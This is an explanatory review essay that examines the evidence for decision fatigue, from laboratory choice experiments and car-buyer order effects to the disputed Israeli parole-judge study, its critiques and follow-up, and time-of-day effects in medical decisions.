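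These effects are so large and consistent that they are hard to believe. Even if each true effect was exactly as large as the one observed, the chance that all six experiments would produce a significant result with so few people is only about one in eight. If each true effect was 0.5, the chance is below one in 2,000. Such a run of successes is more likely if some unsuccessful experiments or analyses went unreported.

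The multi-laboratory replications of ego depletion, including the one that Vohs led, can't settle whether making many choices causes depletion, because none of them used choosing as the tiring task. Moller, Deci and Ryan reported in 2006 that people who freely chose their favourite option showed no depletion, but these people had made only one or two pleasant choices.

Another difficulty is that choosers may have thought harder than people who read or rated. Vohs and colleagues addressed this by sending 64 students to a website for customising a Dell computer. Some chose the options they wanted, others formed an opinion of the options without selecting any, and a third group clicked on options that someone else had picked. Everyone then worked on anagrams for as long as they liked. The choosers stopped after 379 seconds on average, compared with 514 seconds for those who had only formed an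 opinion and 571 for those who had clicked on someone else's choices.

The difference between choosing and deliberating matters most because it would separate the effect of deciding from that of the thinking that comes before it. This difference was barely significant (t = 2.01, when about 2.00 was needed). The researchers report that they added the last 12 students after an analysis of the first 52 was inconclusive. Adding participants once after a result narrowly misses significance raises the risk of a false positive only from 5% to about 6%, so this is a small flaw. But a result so close to the threshold, from about 20 people per group, is weak support for a theory of deciding.

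The researchers also varied how long people spent choosing. Of 100 students, some picked items for an online wedding gift list for either 4 or 12 minutes, while a control group thought about their route home. Each student was then shown a video that turned out to be mostly static, and the researchers timed how long they waited before telling anyone. Students who had chosen for 12 minutes waited significantly longer than the control group. For those who had chosen for 4 minutes, the difference from the control group was about half as large and not significant, and it depended on whether they had expected to enjoy making the list.

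Vohs and colleagues concluded that more choices cause more depletion, but they compared each group of choosers only with the control group, not with each other. Finding a significant difference for one group and not the other does not show that 12 minutes of choosing was worse than 4. The control task, thinking about the route home, is also a poor match for shopping.

Outside the laboratory, the researchers asked 58 shoppers about the choices they had made that day and then gave them three-digit sums to solve. People who reported more choosing solved fewer sums, even after allowing for how long they had been shopping. How tired they felt did not predict their performance. This is a problem for an explanation based on tiredness, but it fits the pilot study, in which making 60 product choices left people no more tired than rating the products did.

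None of these outcomes was a decision like the ones people had just been making. Drinking less vinegar is not a worse choice, and may even be a better one when people are paid only five cents a cup to drink it.

### Changing the order of the choices

Customers who design a car or a suit make many choices in a row, so researchers can check whether the choices change along the way. Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, ran three field experiments, one with custom-made suits and two with cars. They varied the order in which customers chose the product's attributes and recorded how often customers accepted the default option suggested by the firm.

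Researchers need to vary the order of the choices to separate the effect of order from the effect of what is being chosen. Suppose a manufacturer always asks about the engine early and the gearshift knob at the end. Buyers may accept the standard knob because hardly anyone cares about knobs, so they would accept more defaults late in the sequence even without fatigue. If the order varies, a researcher can compare the same choice of knob near the start and near the end. If the researcher also assigns the orders at random, impatient buyers and those with little money should be equally common in each. Any remaining difference must come from the order, though not necessarily from fatigue.

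The researchers set out their reasoning in a 2008 conference abstract with the same title. It takes effort to judge how much one would like each option, so a long list should tire people more than a short one. The researchers also assumed that people treat each choice almost as if it were the last and therefore spend too much effort early on. They predicted that customers who began with the long lists would accept the default in later choices, even easy ones, while those who began with the short lists would have enough energy left for the long ones.

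MIT Sloan Management Review's *Impulsive?* gives some of the list lengths that car buyers faced. With only those four attributes, the two orders would produce very different loads:

| Choice | Options already seen if the longest list comes first | Options already seen if the shortest list comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Gearshift knob (4 options) | 94 | 0 |
| Wheel rims (13 options) | 81 | 4 |
| Engine and gearbox (25 options) | 56 | 17 |
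| Interior colour (56 options) | 0 | 42 |

Both groups make four choices and see 98 options in all. But buyers who start with the colours have seen an average of 58 options before each choice, compared with 16 for buyers who start with the knobs. The design therefore tests the effect of making hard choices early more than the effect of the number of choices.

Levav and colleagues found that the order of choices affected how likely people were to take the default, which changed the suits they designed and the design and price of the cars they bought. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, buyers who faced more difficult choices early on started accepting defaults sooner, and the price difference averaged more than 1,500 euros per car. The car buyers were real customers spending their own money, so the effect occurred even when the stakes were high.

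This is much better evidence than the vinegar experiments, but it doesn't show that fatigue was the cause. Jonathan Levav later studied another effect of order with Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin, described in the press release *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012). People looked at more options when the sets they chose from grew than when the sets shrank. Someone who starts with four knobs can easily examine all of them and may keep examining every option out of habit, while someone who starts with 56 colours learns to skim. These habits would lead people to behave as the car buyers did even if they weren't tired.

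Buyers may also keep a running total of what they spend. If the attributes with long lists of options are expensive, a buyer who has already spent a lot may take the standard version of what remains. A break halfway through would help distinguish these explanations, because rest should undo fatigue but need not change a habit or a budget.

Polman and Vohs (2016) nevertheless interpret the result as a growing reliance on shortcuts, and call accepting the default a hallmark of decision fatigue. But a buyer who accepts the standard knob may lose nothing. The experiment does show that choices were inconsistent. The groups should have had the same tastes on average, so if they ended up with different cars, some buyers must have chosen differently than they would have in the other order.

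### Thirty choices in a survey

In a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between two profiles, such as two imaginary candidates, whose attributes vary at random. Economists use a similar method, the discrete choice experiment, to work out how much people value each attribute of a product. Asking each person to make more choices gives survey researchers more data for the same money, unless people stop paying attention. Galesic and Bosnjak reported in 2009 that people gave faster and more uniform answers to questions placed later in a questionnaire, which suggests that some of them had stopped paying attention.

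There is no right answer to which candidate a person should prefer, but noise in the choices is still measurable. The rule for rational inattention becomes simple when a person chooses between A and B with no habit that favours either:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/λ))

If A is better by 1 point and λ is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. If λ doubles, they pick it 62% of the time. A rise in λ weakens the influence of every attribute, since each one affects the choice only through the payoffs. By contrast, if a tired voter used a shortcut and looked only at party labels, party would influence the choice more and everything else would influence it less.

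In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues used imaginary Senate candidates and hotel rooms to examine how many attributes a profile can have before the quality of answers suffers. They found that extra attributes add little to the burden on respondents. In a companion study from 2018, the same team asked how many choices people can make in a row. They had 4,921 online workers each make 30 choices between two presidential candidates, with 4 to 20 attributes per candidate. Every profile included education and party, so the researchers could compare the influence of these two attributes from one choice to the next.

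| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education on the chance of being picked (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Share of variation in choices that the two explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

The effect of education fell by only 8% between the second choice and the thirtieth, and that of party by 2%. Sampling error could account for both changes. If the whole fall came from people who had begun to click at random, they would make up only a few per cent of the sample. If people had fallen back on party labels, party would have gained influence at the expense of education, but it did not. Hardly anyone dropped out, and the pattern was similar among 1,613 people recruited through a different survey company.

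The larger drop came after a single choice, too early for choosing to have tired anyone. Perhaps people studied the first table more carefully, or used it to work out which other attributes they wanted to look at. Comparing only the first choice with the last would have shown a decline that researchers could easily have blamed on fatigue.

Practice may have hidden some tiredness, since a person on their twentieth table knows where to look. The researchers also warn that people might tire sooner if they have less experience of surveys or face a harder subject, such as the details of a complex policy. These respondents gave their own opinions on a familiar subject, presidential candidates. People paid to compare AI outputs also choose between pairs, but they often have to find out which output is correct.

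### An hour to a working day of mental effort

Experiments that last for hours usually tire people with tasks other than making decisions, then use decisions to measure the effect. They therefore test mental fatigue rather than decision fatigue specifically, but they can still show how tired people choose.

Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, had one group do 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while another watched relaxing videos for as long. Both groups made economic choices before and after, some about gains and some about losses. As the title indicates, the tired group's preferences became less stable. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects With a Pragmatic Framework*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that people were less consistent when offered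 the same options again. A study of how often people took the default might have missed this inconsistency.

Relaxing videos control for the time that passes, but they differ from the hard task in effort, boredom and probably mood. An easier version of the same work is a better comparison. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues used one in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (2022). For about a working day, one group did tasks that required a lot of mental control, while another did easier ones. Both groups made economic decisions from time to time.

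Only the group with the demanding tasks changed. They shifted toward rewards that came soon and took little effort. Their pupils, which normally widen with mental effort, also widened less while they decided. The other group had spent the day in the experiment too, so the time of day and the length of the session cannot easily explain the result.

Wiehler and colleagues also measured chemicals in the brain with magnetic resonance spectroscopy. People who had done demanding work had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in mental control. The researchers compared this level with the level in the group that had done easy work and with the level in an area involved in vision. They propose that glutamate builds up during hard mental work and has to be cleared away, so the brain makes the area harder to keep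 using.

If that is right, it could explain why λ would rise over a day, which the theory of rational inattention does not. But the experiment does not show that glutamate caused the change in choices, because hard work could have caused both separately. A stronger test would be to alter the build-up of glutamate while keeping the work the same, and see whether people's choices changed.

Theories of fatigue predict that tired people will be less willing to make an effort, but researchers were slow to test this. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* pointed out that others had found such a shift after lost sleep and physical exertion, but not yet after mental work. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, later tracked people's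 willingness to work for rewards from moment to moment. Their data fitted a model with two kinds of fatigue that change at different speeds, both making effort seem less worthwhile. If tiredness goes up and down like this, a decision's place in the sequence is only a rough guide to how tired a person is when they make it.

After long work, people sometimes become more hostile instead of choosing the easy option. Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, found that people who had worked for a long time on demanding tasks showed sleep-like activity in the front of the brain and became more hostile in games played for money. In one game, two players each choose whether to fight over a prize or back down. In another, players contribute to a shared fund and can punish each other, and the tired players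 punished more out of spite. Vohs and colleagues had reported that choosing makes people passive. A theory that explains both results needs to predict when tired people will become passive and when they will become hostile.

Impatient, reluctant or spiteful choices are also not necessarily mistakes. A person who chooses a smaller sum today instead of a larger one later, after a hard day, may regret it tomorrow or may have a good reason for it. None of these experiments asked people to judge cases that had a correct answer, so they cannot show whether tired people become worse at telling cases apart.

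### How long, how hard and how dull a run must be

The effect of working longer depends on the task. Thirty choices between candidates had no measurable effect after the first, and a whole day of easy mental work did not change people's economic choices. Demanding work changed those choices within 60 to 90 minutes in one experiment and over a working day in another. The 2025 depletion experiment, in which half an hour of hard concentration impaired self-control, fits this pattern. Only the 2008 experiments, which are the least reliable, point to an effect within a few minutes.

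Difficulty therefore looks more important than the number of decisions. The results from the car buyers fit this too, if fatigue was the cause, because both groups made the same choices but one met the long lists sooner. These experiments don't establish a threshold at which choices get worse, because nobody lengthened the run of decisions step by step at several levels of difficulty, and each laboratory defined "demanding" differently.

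Less is known about the effect of boredom. Choosing between hundreds of T-shirts and candles is probably more tedious than giving opinions on advertisements, so boredom could explain part of any effect in the 2008 study. But undemanding tasks that lasted all day must have been dull too, and they did not make people more impatient, which suggests that boredom alone is not enough. An experimenter could test this by paying people to make equally difficult choices about things they do and don't find interesting.

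Of these experiments, the one with a full day of hard work most closely resembles the work of a judge or doctor. It makes it plausible that they decide somewhat differently after several hours, particularly by preferring whatever takes less effort. It gives much less reason to expect a change after ten or twenty routine cases.

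## Court records: the parole judges and the dispute over them

The best-known evidence that people decide differently after a run of cases comes from two parole boards in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised the judge, who heard about 23 cases on a typical day and spent an average of six minutes on each. Of the prisoners, 78% wanted parole and the rest wanted another change, such as a move to another prison.

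Each judge stopped twice a day to eat, once for a sandwich and fruit at around ten and once for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions. The judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of each session, and the rate fell to nearly zero by the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings had mentally depleted the judges, who then defaulted to refusing. Refusing does seem to have been easier. Approvals took 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, and the written verdicts averaged 90 words for approvals and 47 for refusals. But the researchers had no measure of depletion. Every break also combined food with rest, so they could not tell which had helped. The result is popularly called the "hungry judge" effect, although they never tested whether hunger caused it.

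The researchers tried to separate the effect of making decisions from the effect of time passing. When they put the number of cases and the minutes since the last break into one analysis, only the number of cases was significant. They took this as a hint that making decisions was the cause, but noted that the two measures were closely correlated (r = 0.72).

That comparison has a further problem. If two judges have each heard eight cases since the break, the one who took longer has probably approved more of them, because approvals take longer. Judges who had approved a larger share of cases earlier in the day were also more likely to approve the next one. Together, these two patterns could hide a decline in approvals over time and make the number of cases look like the better explanation.

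### What the famous graph leaves out

Danziger and colleagues counted a request as refused if the judge postponed it. Postponements made up 48.4% of the refusals, or about 31% of all rulings, so the judges refused only a third of requests outright. A postponement does keep the prisoner where he is, usually for about a month, and the researchers reasoned that it therefore maintains the status quo. But a judge may also postpone a case because a report is missing. If such postponements became more common late in a session, the approval rate would fall even if the judges were no more inclined to refuse anyone.

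The graph also leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session, because few sessions had enough cases to reach the highest positions. Even with this cut, the points on the right come from fewer sessions than the points on the left. The morning session averaged 7.8 cases but ranged from 2 to 28. Refusals are quicker, so a session with mostly refusals has room for more cases. Part of the slope may therefore come from comparing the start of all sessions with the end of a few unusually harsh ones.

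Comparing the first three cases in a session with the last three is less exposed to this problem, because every session has an end. Danziger and colleagues made this comparison for men who had not been in prison before and had a rehabilitation programme waiting for them, and split them into four groups by time served. Across these groups, the judges approved 52% to 63% of the early requests and 9% to 27% of the late ones. The gap is still very large, though one early group and one late group contained fewer than 20 cases.

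The decline was also less smooth than steadily growing fatigue would suggest. Much of the pattern is a jump at the first case of a session, particularly after lunch. The researchers compared the first, second and third cases in each session with later cases in that session, after allowing for a general decline over the day. In their basic analysis, the odds of approval for the first case were 2.3 times those for later cases in the morning, 2.9 times after the snack and about 18 times after lunch. Three of the nine estimates showed no statistically significant difference from later cases, including the one for the second case after the snack.

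### Which prisoners went last

Danziger and colleagues argued that the cases did not get weaker during a session. They wrote that, with rare exceptions, a prisoner's place in the order depended on when his attorney arrived. Attorneys waited in a separate room, where they could not see how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had eaten. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know what the next case would be.

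The researchers also found little difference between early and late cases in the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and the availability of a rehabilitation programme. But the seriousness of the crime and the time served had no consistent effect on the rulings, and 98% of prisoners had a programme, so the recorded facts captured little of what the judges were responding to. Cases that were alike in these respects could still have differed a good deal in strength.

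Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, challenged the account of how cases were ordered. They examined the original data and added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days. They also interviewed attorneys, court and prison staff, and a judge from one of the panels. Their interviewees said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and started on another prison afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one.

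If that is right, the approval rate recovers after lunch because a new list begins with the represented prisoners, and it would recover even if the judge had worked through the break. This explanation also fits awkwardly with the rule about attorneys' arrival times, which cannot give a place to a prisoner who has no attorney.

But legal representation alone cannot explain a fall from 65% to nearly zero. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, approvals would fall only from 35% to 15%, based on the letter's figures. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that attorneys with several clients also presented their best cases first, which would make the decline steeper.

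Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, answered that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that attorneys rarely had enough clients on one day to affect the result. They added legal representation to their analysis and found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. The German legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds this reply inconclusive. Danziger's team knew which prison the cases came from on only five of the 50 days, and they did not report whether accounting for lawyers made the effect smaller. The second problem matters more, because an effect can lose half its size and still be statistically significant.

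### An effect too large for fatigue alone

Another reason for doubt is the size of the drop. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converts a fall from 65% to 5% into the units that psychologists use:

- odds ratio: (0.65 / 0.35) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 35
- Cohen's d: ln(35) × √3 / π ≈ 1.96

The largest effect size in the 2008 choice experiments, which are themselves hard to believe, was 1.35. In the best recent test of ego depletion, half an hour of hard concentration produced an effect size of about 0.33, and the short tasks in the large replications produced almost no effect. An effect size of 0.33 would lower an approval rate of 65% to about 50%.

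The psychologist Daniel Lakens thinks the size of the effect alone is enough to dismiss the study. According to Chatziathanasiou, Lakens compares it to the height difference between young men and young women in the Netherlands. If hunger affected people that strongly, he argues, everyone would have noticed long ago, and society would have organised itself around mealtimes.

This is a good argument against fatigue or hunger causing the whole drop, but a weaker one against fatigue causing some of it. Glöckner acknowledges that judges who have worked all morning may be more tired than students after a short task. A modest effect of fatigue could have combined with weaker cases at the end of the list.

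### Stopping before a long case

Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases to find out how much of the drop could appear with a judge who never gets tired. He could not reanalyse the original rulings because the people who had given Danziger and colleagues access to the data did not allow them to share it.

The imaginary judge hears cases in random order and makes no mistakes, and 36% of the cases deserve approval. Case lengths vary around the averages in the original study, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The judge works in sessions of up to an hour and can tell whether the next case will fit into the time left. If it won't, she takes her break and begins the next session with that case.

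Since approvals take longer, fewer of them fit as the break gets closer. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the cases that fit is therefore

0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The same calculation for other times shows how late the change comes:

| Minutes left before the break | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
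|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

A low approval rate just before lunch would then not be evidence about the judge's state of mind. Sessions differ in how many cases they hold, so averaging across them spreads the effect over many positions and makes it look like a gradual decline.

Stopping early also raises the approval rate after the break, because the case left over is likely to be long and long cases are more often favourable. If the chance that a case runs into the time limit is proportional to its length, the favourable share of leftover cases is 0.36 × 7.37 / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21), or about 44%. In Glöckner's simulation, sessions began with an approval rate of about 45%.

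This argument assumes that the judge can tell roughly how long the next case will take, but not that she knows how she will rule. She might be able to tell from a thick file or the presence of a lawyer, or a clerk might mention that the case is complicated. Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about the next case. If that is right, this form of selective stopping could not have happened. Neither side observed what a judge could see when she decided to stop.

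The depth of the drop also depends on how much hearing times are assumed to vary. Glöckner chose a standard deviation of two minutes to avoid generating negative times, but in the real hearings it was about five. He also tried a skewed distribution, in which a few cases take very long, and again found a downward slope. With the values he used, however, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit into five minutes, so 28% of those that fit would be favourable. With one minute left, the share would still be about 25%. Realistic variation in times could therefore lower approvals from about 44% to 25%, a much smaller drop than the original one.

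Glöckner then took away the judge's foresight, so that she stopped after whichever case went over the limit. The effect disappeared, and it came back only when he removed the last 5% of the cases in each session and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before. Even then, the drop was only about 15 percentage points. Trimming the end of a session tends to remove an approval, because the last case is the one that went over the limit, and such cases are usually long and therefore more often approvals.

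Even this smaller artefact may not apply. Danziger and colleagues mention the trimming only for their graphs, and say they did it because few cases had high positions. That suggests they pooled the days and cut off the highest positions, which would not change the approval rates at earlier ones.

Glöckner acknowledges that his account can't easily explain the high approval rate at the start of the day, since judges are unlikely to carry cases over from the day before. He thinks it also can't easily explain why approvals fell with the minutes since a break as well as with the number of cases. He concludes that the original study overestimated the effect of order, but leaves open whether a smaller effect exists.

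### New rulings from the same courts

The best evidence on that question comes from an August 2025 discussion paper, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data by hand from Israeli parole files for 2005, 2006 and 2008, mainly to find out whether early release makes prisoners less likely to return to prison. To test this, they needed something that changes a prisoner's chance of release but doesn't depend on the prisoner, and they used his place in the session.

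They began with 2,360 cases and left out, among others, postponements, changes to prison conditions, deals agreed beforehand and cases with missing records. In the remaining 804 rulings, the approval rate fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% at the latest positions. After allowing for the judge, the day of the week and the facts in the file, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (standard error 0.32).

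| | 2011 study | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings analysed | 1,112 | 804 |
| Hearing days | 50 | 82 |
| Postponements | Counted as refusals | Left out |
| Requests approved overall | 36% | 58% |
| Approval rate within a session | 65% to nearly zero | 60% to about 30% |
| The same fall as Cohen's d | 1.96 | 0.69 |
| How the order was set, according to the researchers | By the attorney's arrival | At random by the prison service |

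The treatment of postponements explains much of the difference in overall approval rates. If Danziger and colleagues had left them out, their approval rate would have been 52% instead of 36%. Meier and colleagues suggest that the slopes differ partly because the 2011 study omitted the last 5% of cases. When they counted postponements as refusals, their results for the effect of release stayed within the range of error of their main estimates.

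If the chance of parole falls by 1.38 percentage points with each place in a session, the eleventh prisoner is about 14 points less likely to get parole than the first. A fall from 60% to 46% corresponds to a d of about 0.31, almost the same as the effect of half an hour's concentration in the laboratory. So the objection that the effect is impossibly large does not apply to the new estimate. Most prisoners' chances would fall by less, because the median position was four or five.

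#### Lawyers and session length

Meier and colleagues also tested the main objections to the 2011 study. Prisoners heard later were again less likely to have a lawyer, consistent with Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's objection. Representation was 17 percentage points more common among the first three cases than among later ones, and a prisoner with a lawyer was 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives about 3 points, so representation can explain only a small part of the early advantage.

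The researchers also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and the estimates were in the same direction in both groups. Adjusting for the lawyer's experience or the prison of origin made little difference, though they had this information for only some cases.

The data also gave little support to selective stopping, the idea that judges put off long cases until after the break. If they did, sessions should begin with unusually long cases, but case length hardly changed with position. Removing the cases heard just before a break should also eliminate the decline. Meier and colleagues removed the last case of each session, then the last three, and in another test the final five minutes. The decline became smaller in some of these tests but did not disappear. It also remained when they controlled for the length of the previous case and for whether the judge had just granted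 parole.

These checks make it unlikely that lawyers or lunch plans explain the whole slope, but later prisoners may still have had weaker cases in ways the files do not record. Meier and colleagues estimate that such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to reduce the slope to zero. This estimate is useful only if the recorded facts are a fair guide to the hidden ones. By law, judges must consider expert opinions and pending charges, for example, and the data contain neither directly.

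#### Three accounts of how the cases were ordered

The argument from hidden differences would be much weaker if the order of cases were random. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the Israel Prison Service set the order at random when the researchers collected their data, although late vans or lawyers could change it. In 2011, two of the same researchers wrote that the order depended on when the attorney arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said the list went prison by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last.

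These descriptions may refer to different years, or some may describe the rules and others what the staff did. But a fully random order should not put prisoners with lawyers first. The 17-point difference in representation is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The order was therefore not fully random, and whatever moved prisoners with lawyers forward could have moved other strong cases forward too.

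Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim, two of the three researchers behind the 2011 study, are among the follow-up's four authors, so it is also not an independent replication. The files are confidential and the team agreed not to distribute the data, so outsiders cannot easily check the analysis. The follow-up is a discussion paper, which makes it provisional. These limits do not make the results wrong, and the team published an effect much smaller than the one that made the first study famous.

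### How one ruling relates to the next

According to Meier and colleagues, at least one outside group, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, has examined the original data. In 2017 they reproduced the main patterns, including the lack of a relationship between a prisoner's recorded characteristics and his position in the hearing order. They also found that the rulings imperfectly matched a formal model of how judges drift toward the status quo. At any given position, judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner.

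This pattern is hard to explain with a simple theory of depletion. Approvals take more time and writing than refusals, so a judge who has just granted parole should be more tired, and more likely to refuse the next request, than one who has just refused it. In the data, judges were more likely to grant parole after a grant than after a refusal. Similar cases may have come up together, as they would if the list went prison by prison, or some judges may have been more generous on some days. Daljord and colleagues could not test whether other kinds of fatigue, anger or hunger were responsible.

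Each of the parole judges' rulings tended to resemble the previous one, which also counts against two other explanations. Approvals would tend to follow refusals if judges contrasted each prisoner with the one before, or if they fell for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue reported in 2016 that asylum judges are susceptible to this fallacy.

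Asylum courts also provide an example of the opposite trend. Plonsky and colleagues studied judges who decided up to five cases a day, and found in 2019 that applicants whose cases came early were less likely to receive asylum. If refusal is the default in asylum cases as well, these judges chose the default less often as the day went on. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the setting, the judges or the number of cases. Five cases may be too few to tire anybody, so the study is weak evidence against fatigue, but it does show that a case's place in the day can be related to the judge's decision in a way that fatigue does not explain.

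Other findings about tired or distracted judges have been disputed too. In 2017 Cho, Barnes and Guanara found that American judges imposed longer prison sentences just after the clocks went forward, when people lose an hour of sleep. Chatziathanasiou reports that the legal scholar Holger Spamann showed that this effect disappears when cases without a prison sentence are also counted. Using a larger sample, Spamann also failed to reproduce a finding that immigration judges are harsher on hot days. Both disputes, like the one about postponed parole requests, show that results can depend greatly on which rulings a researcher includes.

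### Hungry judges as an argument for AI in courts

By October 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,415 citations of the parole study. Chatziathanasiou found that it had become a standard reference in writing about artificial intelligence in law. Some courts use programs such as COMPAS, which gives the judge an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics object that such programs may disadvantage certain groups, that their workings are a trade secret and that judges may rely on them too much. Others cite the parole study in reply, arguing that human judges are biased too, since their rulings depend on when they last ate.

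Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias can be a reason to consider software but argues that this study should not be used to make the case. If the effect is not real, a court that adopts an algorithm to remove it takes on new risks without fixing anything. He also worries about trust in the courts. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland used the study to suggest that Germany should put its judges on a diet to cure lenient sentencing.

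His warning is sound, but he goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Other possible explanations for a result do not rule out the effect, and the 2025 paper makes some effect of order more likely. Even so, a real order effect would not by itself justify the software, because a program that gives the same answer at nine o'clock and at noon may be wrong both times. Anyone proposing to replace or assist a judge with software would have to compare how often each is wrong, and the parole study has no data on that.

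Meier and colleagues propose compulsory breaks for judges. Breaks would help if favourable rulings decline because judges get tired, hungry or irritable, but not if the decline comes from the order in which cases are heard. Shuffling the cases would spread any disadvantage more fairly either way, but it would not make the rulings better.

### Whether the later rulings were worse

Together, the two sets of parole data probably show that the order of cases affects parole decisions, though the more careful estimate of the effect is much smaller than the famous one. Fatigue is a reasonable explanation, but so are hunger, worsening mood and weaker cases toward the end of the list. None of the studies measured how tired the judges were.

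An order effect means some similar prisoners received different rulings, which is unfair whatever the cause. It does not show that the judges became worse at telling good candidates for parole from bad ones, because they may only have applied a stricter standard.

Meier and colleagues followed up the prisoners and found that each place later in the session raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. They think this happened because later prisoners were less likely to get parole, and staying in prison longer makes people more likely to reoffend.

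But this requires parole to lower the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points (standard error 26) for prisoners whose ruling depended on their place in the list. That is a very large effect, since only 42% of all the prisoners returned and parole usually spared them no more than the last third of their sentence. Given the standard error, the true effect could be much smaller. The prisoners heard later may also have been riskier to begin with, which would make it sensible to refuse more of them, but prisoners heard early and late had similar numbers of previous imprisonments and similar records of behaviour in prison.

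Researchers could use the same records to test the judges' skill more directly. Prisoners who do not get parole still leave prison eventually, so their reoffending can be tracked too. Overall, 49.9% of those who served their full term returned to prison, compared with 36.7% of those released early. Parole itself may explain some of that gap, but some of it presumably reflects the judges' ability to identify prisoners who are less likely to reoffend. The gap should be narrower among later cases if the judges lost that ability during a session, but need not be if they only became stricter.

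## Medical records: prescriptions, referrals and a preregistered test

Clinics record far more decisions than parole boards do, and a doctor or nurse often makes twenty or thirty similar ones in a day. Researchers have used these records to check whether prescriptions, referrals and other decisions change as the day goes on. The best-known studies found that they do, but a large preregistered test found no such change.

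### Antibiotics, operations and urgent referrals

In 2014 Linder, Doctor and colleagues reported in *Time of day and the decision to prescribe antibiotics* that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a clinic session went on. According to HealthDay (2014), the study covered 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections over 17 months. Prescribing increased through the morning and again through the afternoon, and about 5% more patients got antibiotics at the end of a session than at the beginning. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for 44% of the infections overall, and were 26% more likely to do so in the fourth hour than in the first (*Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon*, Becker's Hospital Review).

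The 5% and 26% figures are consistent if the first is in percentage points and the second refers to odds. If doctors prescribe antibiotics to 42% of patients in the first hour, raising the odds by 26% takes the rate to about 48%. Raising the probability itself by 26% would take it to 53%, which is too high to match the 5% figure. A 26% increase in the odds corresponds to a d of only about 0.13.

The usual explanation is that prescribing is the easy option, because it satisfies the patient and takes less time than explaining why an antibiotic won't treat a virus. But a doctor who is running late has the same reason to prescribe, even if she isn't tired, and clinics tend to fall further behind as a session goes on.

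Orthopaedic surgeons' decisions seemed to change more. In 2019 Emil Persson and colleagues studied 848 appointments from 133 shifts at a Swedish hospital. According to Andersson and colleagues, the surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. Persson and colleagues explain in the interview *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries* that patients' problems should not have affected their appointment times, so the first patients of a shift can be fairly compared with later ones. The surgeons also had no financial reason to favour or avoid operating.

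A fall that large would take an unusually long shift. Healthcare Economist quotes the study's estimate that the odds of an operation fell by 10.5% with each further appointment (odds ratio 0.895, 95% confidence interval 0.842 to 0.951). If surgeons operated on 40% of their first patients, that rate would bring the figure down to 20% only by the tenth patient, and the average shift had between six and seven appointments. For the sixth patient, the figure would be about 28%, though given the confidence interval it could be anywhere from 22% to 34%.

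Even if the order of patients was random, factors other than fatigue could change over a run of appointments. For example, a surgeon with a limited number of operating slots may require stronger reasons to operate once she has filled several.

Allan and colleagues studied the Scottish helpline with a larger sample, about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses, who made up 37% of the national workforce. They concluded that decisions become predictably more conservative with every consecutive decision since a break. The data can't show that the shift happens with every decision, because a trend fitted to thousands of calls describes the average change from one call to the next. A jump after several calls could produce the same trend as a small step at every call.

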